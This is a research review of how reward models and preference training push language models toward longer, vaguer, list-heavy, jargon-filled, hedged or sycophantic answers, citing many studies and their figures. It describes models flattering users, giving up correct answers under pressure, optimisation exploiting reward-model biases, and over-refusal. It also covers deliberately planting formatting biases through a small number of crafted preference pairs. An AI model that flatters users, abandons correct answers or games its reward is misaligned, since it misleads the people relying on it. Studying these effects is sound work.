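Correlations cannot separate the effect of a feature from the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. Longer answers tend to contain more facts, and answers full of technical terms often come from experts. To isolate a feature's effect, an auditor needs two answers that differ in that feature and as little else as possible.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o first rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result without it. The researchers compared only the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions required expert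 knowledge.

They then calculated skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of people choose different versions. Skew should match the rate at which people choose the version with more of the feature, which may be far from 50%.

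Both statistics are necessary because reward models and people can favour a feature equally often while disagreeing about individual answers. The four reward models in the study chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of those pairs. Across all five features, average miscalibration was 39.4%.

The reward models' choices had an average correlation of +0.36 with the presence of a feature, compared with −0.12 for people's choices on the same pairs. People mildly disliked these features overall, but the models favoured them. Because the models reversed people's preferences instead of exaggerating them, a theory that training amplifies what labelers like would not predict this result from people's judgements.

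The average conceals differences between features:

- **Length.** People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time.
- **Structure.** The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked structure about as much.
- **Jargon.** People chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time. The reward models were close to indifferent, at 47.5%.
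- **Vagueness.** The reward models scored the vaguer version higher about 61% of the time and disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. In one example, people preferred a specific account of how researchers have studied clarifying questions, but the model favoured a broad list of headings with little under any of them.
- **Sycophancy.** The reward models resembled people in their overall rate, but general-purpose models acting as judges did not. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

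The last result matters when developers use AI judges to produce preference data, because the judges could introduce a bias that human labelers would not.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train all four reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, it was the preferred answer 54.4% of the time. This need not conflict with people's dislike of jargon in the rewritten pairs. In ordinary data, technical terms may accompany better content, and a reward model can learn to reward the terms themselves. Rewriting removes that link, so people can see that the jargon adds nothing.

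That explanation does not cover length, vagueness or sycophancy, whose relationship with people's choices was about the same in the training sample as in the rewritten pairs. The reward models' biases on those features must have some other source, such as a few influential pairs or the language models that developers started from.

### Teaching a reward model that a feature can lose

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds artificial pairs that break the link between a feature and being preferred. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They kept the original preference labels, so the reward model trained on pairs in which the answer with the feature was rejected. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature were enough to change the scores.

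| Feature | Change in skew, in points (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

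The reward models' agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For length, they gave the longer version the higher score less often, but there is only weak evidence that they agreed with people more. For structure and sycophancy, the estimates suggest less agreement, although the intervals include zero. The reward models had not favoured those two features more than people did, so training against them risked overcorrecting.

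Average scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train policies with the corrected reward models, so the experiment does not show whether the outputs would have become less vague or contained less jargon.

### How few biased pairs are enough

Formatting is easier to isolate than length because researchers can remove bold type or bullet points without changing a word. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, used this to introduce a formatting bias and trace its effect on outputs. They took a public preference dataset and deleted every pair in which an answer contained the format under study. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in that format, with the formatted version marked as preferred.

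Without any added pairs, the reward model scored the version with a list higher in 51% of 200 test pairs. Adding list pairs equal to 0.14% of the dataset, or about 100 pairs at most, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, the rate rose from 57.5% to 61% with the smaller addition and to 88% with the larger.

These percentages make the bias look weaker than it was. Only mixed pairs give direct information about a format, and here all of them favored the same side. A bias can appear in just 0.7% of all pairs and still be present in every mixed pair. For a rare feature, an auditor should therefore count the mixed pairs and check how they split.

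The researchers next trained policies against a reward model with both biases planted. The reward model scored the version with bold type higher in 83% of test pairs and the version with a list higher in 80%. The starting model almost never used bold type but often wrote lists.

| Policy | Answers with bold type | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| DPO on one fixed batch of answers | 4.2% | 44.8% |
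| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| DPO in three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |

Each method used the same number of prompts, about 60,000. DPO on a fixed batch learned only from the starting model's answers, few of which contained bold type. The other methods kept drawing new answers from the policy as it changed. As bold type became more common in those answers, the reward model had more chances to reinforce it. The three-round version also reset its reference model after each round, so the penalty for moving away from the original model did not accumulate.

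Bold type and lists had nearly equal win rates in the reward model, but three rounds of DPO multiplied the odds of bold type by about 99 and the odds of a list by only about 3.4. Growth also depends on the size of the score gaps, so an auditor who wants to forecast it should record those gaps as well as the win rates.

The planted bias was not unusually strong by the standards of ordinary training. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared their policies with a published model that had the same starting point and settings, but whose reward model was trained on a larger collection of public preference data with no deliberately planted bias. That model used bold type in 41.5% of its answers.

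Deleting the suspect pairs did not solve the problem either. The reward model trained without any bold or list pairs still slightly favoured bold type, at 57.5% of 200 pairs, though this is barely distinguishable from an even split. When the researchers used it for DPO on a model that already tended to use formatting, bold type and lists both became more common. In a separate test on unfiltered data, deletion removed 57% of the pairs, and the resulting reward model performed worse on other tasks.

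### Length growth without a separate reward model

DPO lengthens answers too. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, it raised mean length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect on two datasets with only a slight bias towards longer answers. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Models trained with DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data, and stronger optimisation pressure made them longer still. On the dialogue data, answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the training pairs, and they kept growing.

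An auditor can still recover a reward from the log-ratio of each answer's new and old probabilities. Park and colleagues found that this implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, but length explained between 30% and 46% of its variation on answers written by the trained policy. An auditor who checked only the preference data would have missed this link to length.

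However, part of the second correlation would appear even if training never favoured length. The implicit reward of an answer is a sum over its tokens. When the policy writes the answer itself, each token adds a positive amount on average, because the policy tends to choose tokens whose probability training has raised. Longer answers therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward. The doubling of answer length is stronger evidence of a bias than this correlation.

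Park and colleagues reduced the growth in answer length by adding a term for the difference in length to the DPO loss. Compared with standard DPO at similar answer lengths, this raised win rates by up to about 20 points on dialogue and 15 on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) traces part of the problem to the DPO loss, which it shows is sensitive to length. Its modified version of DPO, which separates verbosity from the rest of the answer's probability, shortened outputs by 10% to 40% and improved performance.

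### Newer reward models can penalise length

By 2023, researchers were already trying to remove length bias from reward models. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a small model alongside the main one to absorb the effect of length. They added noise to the small model's input so that it could learn little about meaning, then discarded it before reinforcement learning. Developers have since also curated preference data to remove the bias.

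These efforts have changed the direction of the bias in some reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a verbose correct answer. The concise answers averaged 171 words and the verbose ones 477. A reward model without a length bias would score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or verbose.

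All five models failed this test, but in different directions. An older DeBERTa-based model was at chance when the correct answer was concise and did much better when it was verbose. Several newer models, among the strongest available, did worse when the correct answer was verbose. On some problems they scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A length penalty should not outweigh correctness, though it may be reasonable to mark down a 477-word answer to a simple sum.

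The same reward model can favour longer answers on some tasks and shorter ones on others. One of the newer models, built on Llama 3.1 8B, penalised verbosity in mathematics, but its scores correlated positively with length (+0.27) on RewardBench 2, a broader test. A single figure for a reward model's length bias is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used to measure it.

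Pooling prompts can also mislead an auditor. Some questions call for long answers and also tend to receive high scores, which correlates length with reward across prompts even if the reward model is neutral about length on each one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested a correction by Huang and colleagues that adjusts rewards for length across all prompts together. On a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, all four newer models ended up penalising length, three of them with a stronger correlation than before the correction. The within-prompt result is the relevant one because training and best-of-N compare answers to the same prompt.

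Length bias, measured within prompts, is now much weaker in leading open reward models. Fein and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.10 in magnitude on general instructions, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in Singhal and colleagues' reward models. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but the gap is large. Fein and colleagues reduced the correlation to 0.04 by finding the direction in a model's internal activations that separates verbose from concise answers and removing it before the model calculates a score.

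These measurements concern open reward models. They do not show whether commercial chatbots' answers are getting longer or shorter, because developers combine several reward signals and can also set length through instructions or example answers.

### What people value in longer answers

Some of the preference for length is legitimate. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues report that on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers to their own questions, preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. These users had their own reasons for asking and could judge whether the extra text helped.

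Samples from Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT policy show that training could improve an answer or just make it longer. Asked which mixture a strong magnet could separate, the starting model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained policy correctly chose iron and aluminium nails and explained why at length. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. The trained policy wrote a rambling paragraph about comfort, safety and medical conditions before concluding that it was mostly a matter of choice.

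The experiment with rewritten answers helps to reconcile these findings. When GPT-4o lengthened an answer without changing anything else, people chose the longer version only about a third of the time. Arena users, by contrast, compared answers from different models, where extra length often came with extra content. Most plausibly, people like what longer answers usually contain and mildly dislike length for its own sake. A reward model that learns only the correlation between length and preference will reward both the content and the length itself.

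A penalty on length alone can therefore make answers less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from its reward for each token. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither accuracy nor confidence.

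Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Training still pushes the reward up after one feature is suppressed, so it shifts towards other features that the reward model also scores highly. The penalty may also have done some of the damage directly, since a shorter answer leaves less room to work through a question. Either way, a developer who tracked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

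Length is also linked to sycophancy, and in one study the sycophantic answers were shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict and whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. Disagreeing with someone usually takes more explanation than agreeing, so a length penalty could encourage models to agree, although the sycophancy measure in the study's own training experiment showed no significant change.

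## Measuring sycophancy before and after preference training

A program can measure an answer's length from the text alone, but to recognise sycophancy an auditor also needs to know whether the user was right, or how the model would have answered someone with a different opinion. Researchers have devised several tests that supply this context, and the choice of test can determine whether preference training appears to make a model more sycophantic.

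### Tests for sycophancy

The most direct test is to ask a model the same question with and without a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and compare the answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

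The same comparison works for feedback. In one example, Claude 2 commented on a sound argument about why the sun looks white from space. It praised the reasoning when the user claimed to like the argument, but when the user claimed to dislike it, the model wrongly objected that sunlight does not contain a true mix of visible wavelengths. Sharma and colleagues also measured mimicry by attributing famous poems to the wrong poets, asking for an analysis and counting the answers that repeated the mistake without correcting it. The models could name the right poet when asked directly.

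Another test challenges the model after it answers. When told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. Some of these changes corrected real errors, so a good measure counts only switches from a right answer to a wrong one. SycEval calls these switches regressive sycophancy.

In tests that use questions of opinion, users introduce themselves, state a view and ask the model to choose between two positions. These questions have no right answer for the model to abandon, so the tests measure how often it agrees with the user. A model that ignored the user's view would agree with it about half the time, so the neutral score is 50% rather than zero.

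*ELEPHANT* (2025) extends the idea to personal advice. It defines social sycophancy as excessive preservation of the user's "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran this benchmark in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using GPT-4o to check answers for emotional validation, indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing. A separate test uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The model reads the same conflict as told by each side and counts as sycophantic if it clears both sides of blame.

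The checks on single answers can count kindness as sycophancy. When *FIGS* (2026) applied them to replies from GPT-5.6-Luna, cold replies designed to minimise all three scores passed, but most failed the paper's own check for an appropriate amount of validation. A higher score may therefore reflect warmer language rather than worse judgement. The two-sided conflict test largely avoids this problem, because a model can be kind to both people without telling both that they were right.

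How often a suggestion flips a model's factual answers can be a misleading measure of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates how far a suggestion moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer, measuring both as log-odds between the model's own answer and the suggested one. Suppose a model favours the right answer by 1 and a suggestion shifts it by 2, so the answer flips. If training raises the lead to 5 and the shift to 3, the answer no longer flips, although the suggestion now has more influence. Post-training multiplied the lead by about 2 to 20 in the models tested, so a lower flip rate was weak evidence that suggestions influenced them less.

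Merely mentioning an option, with a sentence such as "One of the listed options is B", produced between half and all of the shift that a professor's endorsement did, so part of that shift isn't deference.

### What labelers reward

If sycophancy grows the way length does, labelers should show at least a mild preference for agreement. Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They used logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the others fixed. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

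Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer labelers preferred, though assertiveness sometimes ranked higher. Labelers also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A win rate of 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, close to the gap in the hypothetical compliment example, so the bias towards agreement is mild, but strong optimisation could amplify it.

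However, agreeing with someone who is right is helpful, and the regression did not separate such agreement from flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge both the user's claims and how far each answer endorsed them. It examined HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judge answers as if they had written the prompts; Chatbot Arena, where users wrote their own prompts; and Community Alignment, which has labelers in five countries.

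| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable answer, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Even when users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the preferred answer in Chatbot Arena was more agreeable than the rejected one 23.4 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. The difference was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment it was −2.3 points, a slight preference for correction. The large figure for Chatbot Arena fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people favour agreement more when they wrote the prompt. However, the datasets also differ in their topics and in the models that wrote the answers, so this comparison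 cannot confirm the conjecture.

Sharma and colleagues tested more directly whether judges would choose a persuasive falsehood over a correction. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write a convincing answer in support of each. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

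Crowdworkers also compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections, with five people judging each pair. They usually chose the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had no internet access and were judging a conversation in which someone else had stated the misconception.

Each sycophantic answer in these results was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary sycophantic answers would probably win less often. The 95% figure may also partly reflect a bias against one-line replies.

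### How optimisation changed each kind of sycophancy

A reward model that sometimes favours flattery does not necessarily increase every kind of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues drew up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness and used Claude 2's reward model to select among them. As the number of answers grew, the selected answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a wrong attribution.

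Reinforcement learning gave different results. While Anthropic trained Claude 2, biased feedback and mimicry increased, but deference to wrong suggestions did not. In another run, against a reward model with 52 billion parameters, biased feedback and deference increased, but mimicry showed no clear trend. All three kinds of sycophancy were already present when reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute too.

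Optimisation can also reduce sycophancy but leave far more of it than a better reward would. In a further test, Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to write deceptive answers about the misconceptions, then used Claude 2's reward model to select the best of 4,096. On the hardest misconceptions, it chose a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A reward model that always preferred truthful answers would have done so only about 25% of the time, when there was no truthful answer to choose.

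Shapira and colleagues examined individual prompts to find the source of such mixed results. They took factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief and generated 128 answers to each, 64 with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user. They scored the answers with public reward models, and the agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across reward models and slightly larger when the user had challenged an earlier answer.

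On most prompts, then, the reward favoured correction. To test whether the tilt predicts the direction of change, the researchers split the prompts by whether the reward tilted towards agreement, then applied best-of-N to an instruction-tuned model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on the prompts that tilted towards agreement and less often on the others. They had measured the tilt on a different model's answers, so the prediction held across models.

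They also compared the instruction-tuned model with a version trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The PPO version was more sycophantic overall. This is possible even if most prompts tilt towards correction, because weak training changes the model's behaviour most on prompts where it was undecided. Suppose 35% of prompts tilt towards agreement and the rest tilt equally strongly towards correction. If the starting model agrees with the user half the time on the first group but only 5% of the time on the second, weak training still raises sycophancy overall.

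The net result therefore depends on which prompts an evaluation includes, and a different mix could reverse the conclusion about the same model. The tilt measurement is also limited because the model was instructed to agree or correct, and its spontaneous answers might earn different rewards. The PPO comparison pools all the prompts, so it shows a net rise but doesn't test whether the tilt predicted the change on each group.

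### The dispute over where sycophancy begins

Those comparisons all started from a model that had already learned to act as an assistant. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) ran the opinion test on Anthropic models of different sizes after varying amounts of RLHF, including none. Sycophancy rose steeply with model size but depended little on the number of RLHF steps, and it was already present at zero steps. Many readers took the plot of these results as evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy, but critics pointed out that it shows no clear effect in either direction.

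The blogger nostalgebraist ran one of the same opinion tests on OpenAI's base models (*openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, 2023). The model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%, barely above the neutral 50%, and larger models were no more sycophantic. An OpenAI employee later reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4. Two of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

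Perez suggested that the results might conflict because the statistics differed. The original study counted how often the agreeing answer was the more probable one, whereas nostalgebraist averaged its probability. nostalgebraist's results changed very little when recalculated with the original statistic, or when the prompts matched Anthropic's format more closely.

Both sides used models without RLHF as their baseline, but those models came from different companies and were trained on different text. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic's zero-step model had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, in which case the plot would provide little evidence about pretraining. The commenter noted, however, that other wording in the paper suggested it was a true base model.

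Yao and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They tested 13 checkpoints from five families of open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found two behaviours with different origins. One of them, deference to a claim in the prompt, was already present in every pretrained base model. These models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger known for being wrong. For each family, the researchers made ten comparisons between kinds of claim on each of four datasets, and the direction of the difference was the same before and after post-training in 196 of the 200 cases.

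Giving in to a challenge came mainly from post-training. When the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, the base models largely kept their correct answers. Every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base model at the same level of firmness. Naming a wrong alternative had a stronger effect. Post-trained models adopted it on 61% to 100% of questions when the user named it in reply to their answer, but on 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

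However, post-training includes more than preference learning. In the Tülu 3 family, the model was most likely to give in after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO reduced this tendency. In the OLMo 2 family, the tendency grew at every stage.

The prompt format can also affect how base and aligned models compare. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that four of five base models changed their answers in response to misleading cues only 0.2% to 4% as often as their aligned versions. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used the same format for base and aligned models, and only questions that both versions had answered correctly without a cue. Four of the six base models then followed the cues significantly more often than their aligned versions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 81% for the base model and 58% for the aligned version.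 In a chat format, four base models rarely answered correctly even without a cue, and the comparison reversed for three of them.

Yang and colleagues ran three of the tests on three open models at every major training stage. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure. The opinion test comes from Perez and colleagues, and the social score averages four measures from ELEPHANT.

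| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
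| Social, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, but the mean change across all nine was only +0.3 points. The largest rise after SFT came from a different stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which raised OLMo 3's score on the opinion test from 81.8% to 93.5%.

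Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training plays a secondary role, partly because each SFT model already scored at least 92% as high as its preference-trained successor. That ratio understates changes near the top of the scale. For example, Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% on the opinion test doubles the odds of agreeing with the user. In the reweighting formula, that would take as much optimisation as a rise from 50% to 67%.

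Preferences may also have influenced the models earlier, during SFT. Much of the SFT data came from frontier models that had undergone preference training, so a model could pick up their sycophancy by imitation. Preference training had mixed effects in these small open models when compared with the starting model. Compared with the pretrained base model, opinion and social sycophancy rose in every case, while regressive sycophancy fell.

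### Biases that do not come from a taste for agreement

Preference training can raise sycophancy even when the preference data penalise it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 3 7B on 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, challenging the answers with 11 different replies. The share of correct answers the model gave up rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO.

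In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. GPT-4.1 judged most of the rest, and people chose none of the preferred answers. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and none showed a model giving in to a mistaken challenge. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer 10.6% of the time.

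The bias came from the difference between the models that wrote the answers. Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training only on pairs of their answers produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels produced 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on answers from various pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answer-writing models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

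Blank and colleagues trace this to the implicit reward in DPO. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the first model to its probability under the second. This reward is higher for anything the first model does more often than the second, and the policy apparently learns to do more of it even in situations the data never covered. Six other training methods that contrast preferred with rejected answers had a similar effect. Imitating the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase.

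An auditor could not have found this bias by counting mixed pairs, because the feature hardly appears in the data, and when it does, the response containing it tends to be the rejected one. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a leading attribution method flagged as most responsible did not reduce sycophancy. Training on about 75,000 pairs, drawn at random from the 125,000 that the two Qwen models wrote, produced as much sycophancy as the full DPO stage.

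How developers produced the preference data affected sycophancy more than the use of DPO did. Tülu 3's original preference data came from a varied pool of models with GPT as the judge, and DPO on that data slightly reduced sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled sycophancy.

The measured effect of preference training on OLMo 3 also depends heavily on the test. On SycEval, the same DPO stage raised the model's sycophancy score only from 60.5% to 63.8%. SycEval uses rebuttals that escalate to arguments and citations, so the starting model already gave in most of the time and had less room to get worse. The high starting rate cannot be the whole explanation, because the odds of giving in rose only 1.15-fold on SycEval, compared with about 3.5-fold on the other test.

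Ordinary preference data can carry a similar hidden signal. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes selecting 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from a public dataset, favouring those in which an instruction to be extremely sycophantic strengthened a model's preference for the chosen answer. Models trained with DPO on these pairs became more sycophantic than models trained with DPO on a random subset.

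The grading instructions given to AI judges can introduce a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote instructions that either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and social harmony, then trained a small Llama model with each. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the instructions that emphasised these values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it.

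Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress may also change which answers human labelers reward, whether or not those answers agree with the user. Suppose that strained labelers choose the more soothing answer 60% of the time, rested ones choose it 50% of the time, and each group supplies half of the labels. The combined rate is 55% however many labels developers collect. Measuring agreement between labelers would not reveal the problem if they were all under the same strain. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and most of the public evidence about strain comes from content moderation, not preference labeling.

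Sycophancy can also rise without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 prompts designed to invite undue agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the prompt raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. Earlier conversation with a different persona also raised it, while long passages of unrelated analysis slightly lowered it. If a developer introduces user profiles along with a new model, a rise in agreement could come from either change. The before-and-after comparison therefore has to use the same context for both models.

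## Measuring hedging, where the shift can run the other way

Hedging is harder to assess than length because the word covers three behaviours. A model may express doubt about a fact ("I think it's Nouakchott, but I'm not sure"). It may add a safety caveat or refuse to answer. Or it may answer so vaguely that it commits to nothing. Training can push these behaviours in different directions, so a claim about "hedging" is hard to interpret unless it specifies the behaviour.

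### How to count each behaviour

To measure expressed doubt, researchers usually count weakeners (phrases that signal doubt, such as "perhaps") and strengtheners (phrases that signal certainty, such as "definitely"). The word list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) matches whole words, so "maybe" does not also count as "may". It also excludes either kind of phrase if a negation appears in the three words before it, as in "not clearly". Such lists still count some advice as doubt, such as "You may want to see a doctor". Longer answers contain more of both kinds of phrase, so an auditor should record weakeners per thousand words as well as the share of answers that contain one.

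Another method is to ask the model how confident it is and compare its ratings with its accuracy. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that always states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 20 points. This comparison matters because hedging phrases do not reliably track a model's underlying certainty, as *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes. A model that uses more weakeners is therefore not necessarily more honest about what it knows.

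The usual statistic for refusals is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that a model declines. Test sets tend to use prompts that only look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The count should exclude answers of "I don't know", which are an extreme form of expressed doubt.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) measures the leaning towards refusal without sampling any answers. For each harmless prompt, it takes a fixed refusal and a fixed helpful answer and computes

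margin = log P(refusal) − log P(helpful answer)

A short refusal can have the higher probability just because it has fewer tokens, so the sign of the margin is hard to interpret. Comparing two models' margins on the same pairs is more informative and can reveal a drift before refusals become common.

Measuring vagueness requires a human or AI judge, because a sentence such as "Many factors play a role" is vague but contains no hedging word. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour vague answers more than people do, but they measured this in reward scores, not in the outputs of a trained policy.

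### A mild dislike of doubt

The best-known evidence that RLHF removes expressed doubt comes from 2023 models. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families on 284 multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any marker of doubt or certainty. With prompts that asked for a certainty level, step-by-step reasoning or both, 20% of answers contained markers of certainty (strengtheners) and 14% contained markers of doubt (weakeners). Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and those with weakeners 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The markers therefore carried some information about accuracy, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

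To find the origin of this style, the researchers examined four preference datasets and an open reward model trained on them.

| Measurement | Plain statements | Strengtheners | Weakeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of preferred texts | – | 2.72% | 4.47% |
| Share of rejected texts | – | 2.95% | 5.02% |
| Average reward score | 4.03 | 0.82 | −1.86 |

Labelers chose plain texts about 9% more often than texts with either strengtheners or weakeners, and they chose texts with weakeners 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. That 8% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on how one reads it. Reweighting multiplies the ratio of strengtheners to weakeners by e^(β × gap), where a larger β means stronger pressure. At β = 10, the ratio would grow by a factor of about 2 to 5, which is enough to reverse a moderate lead for weakeners.

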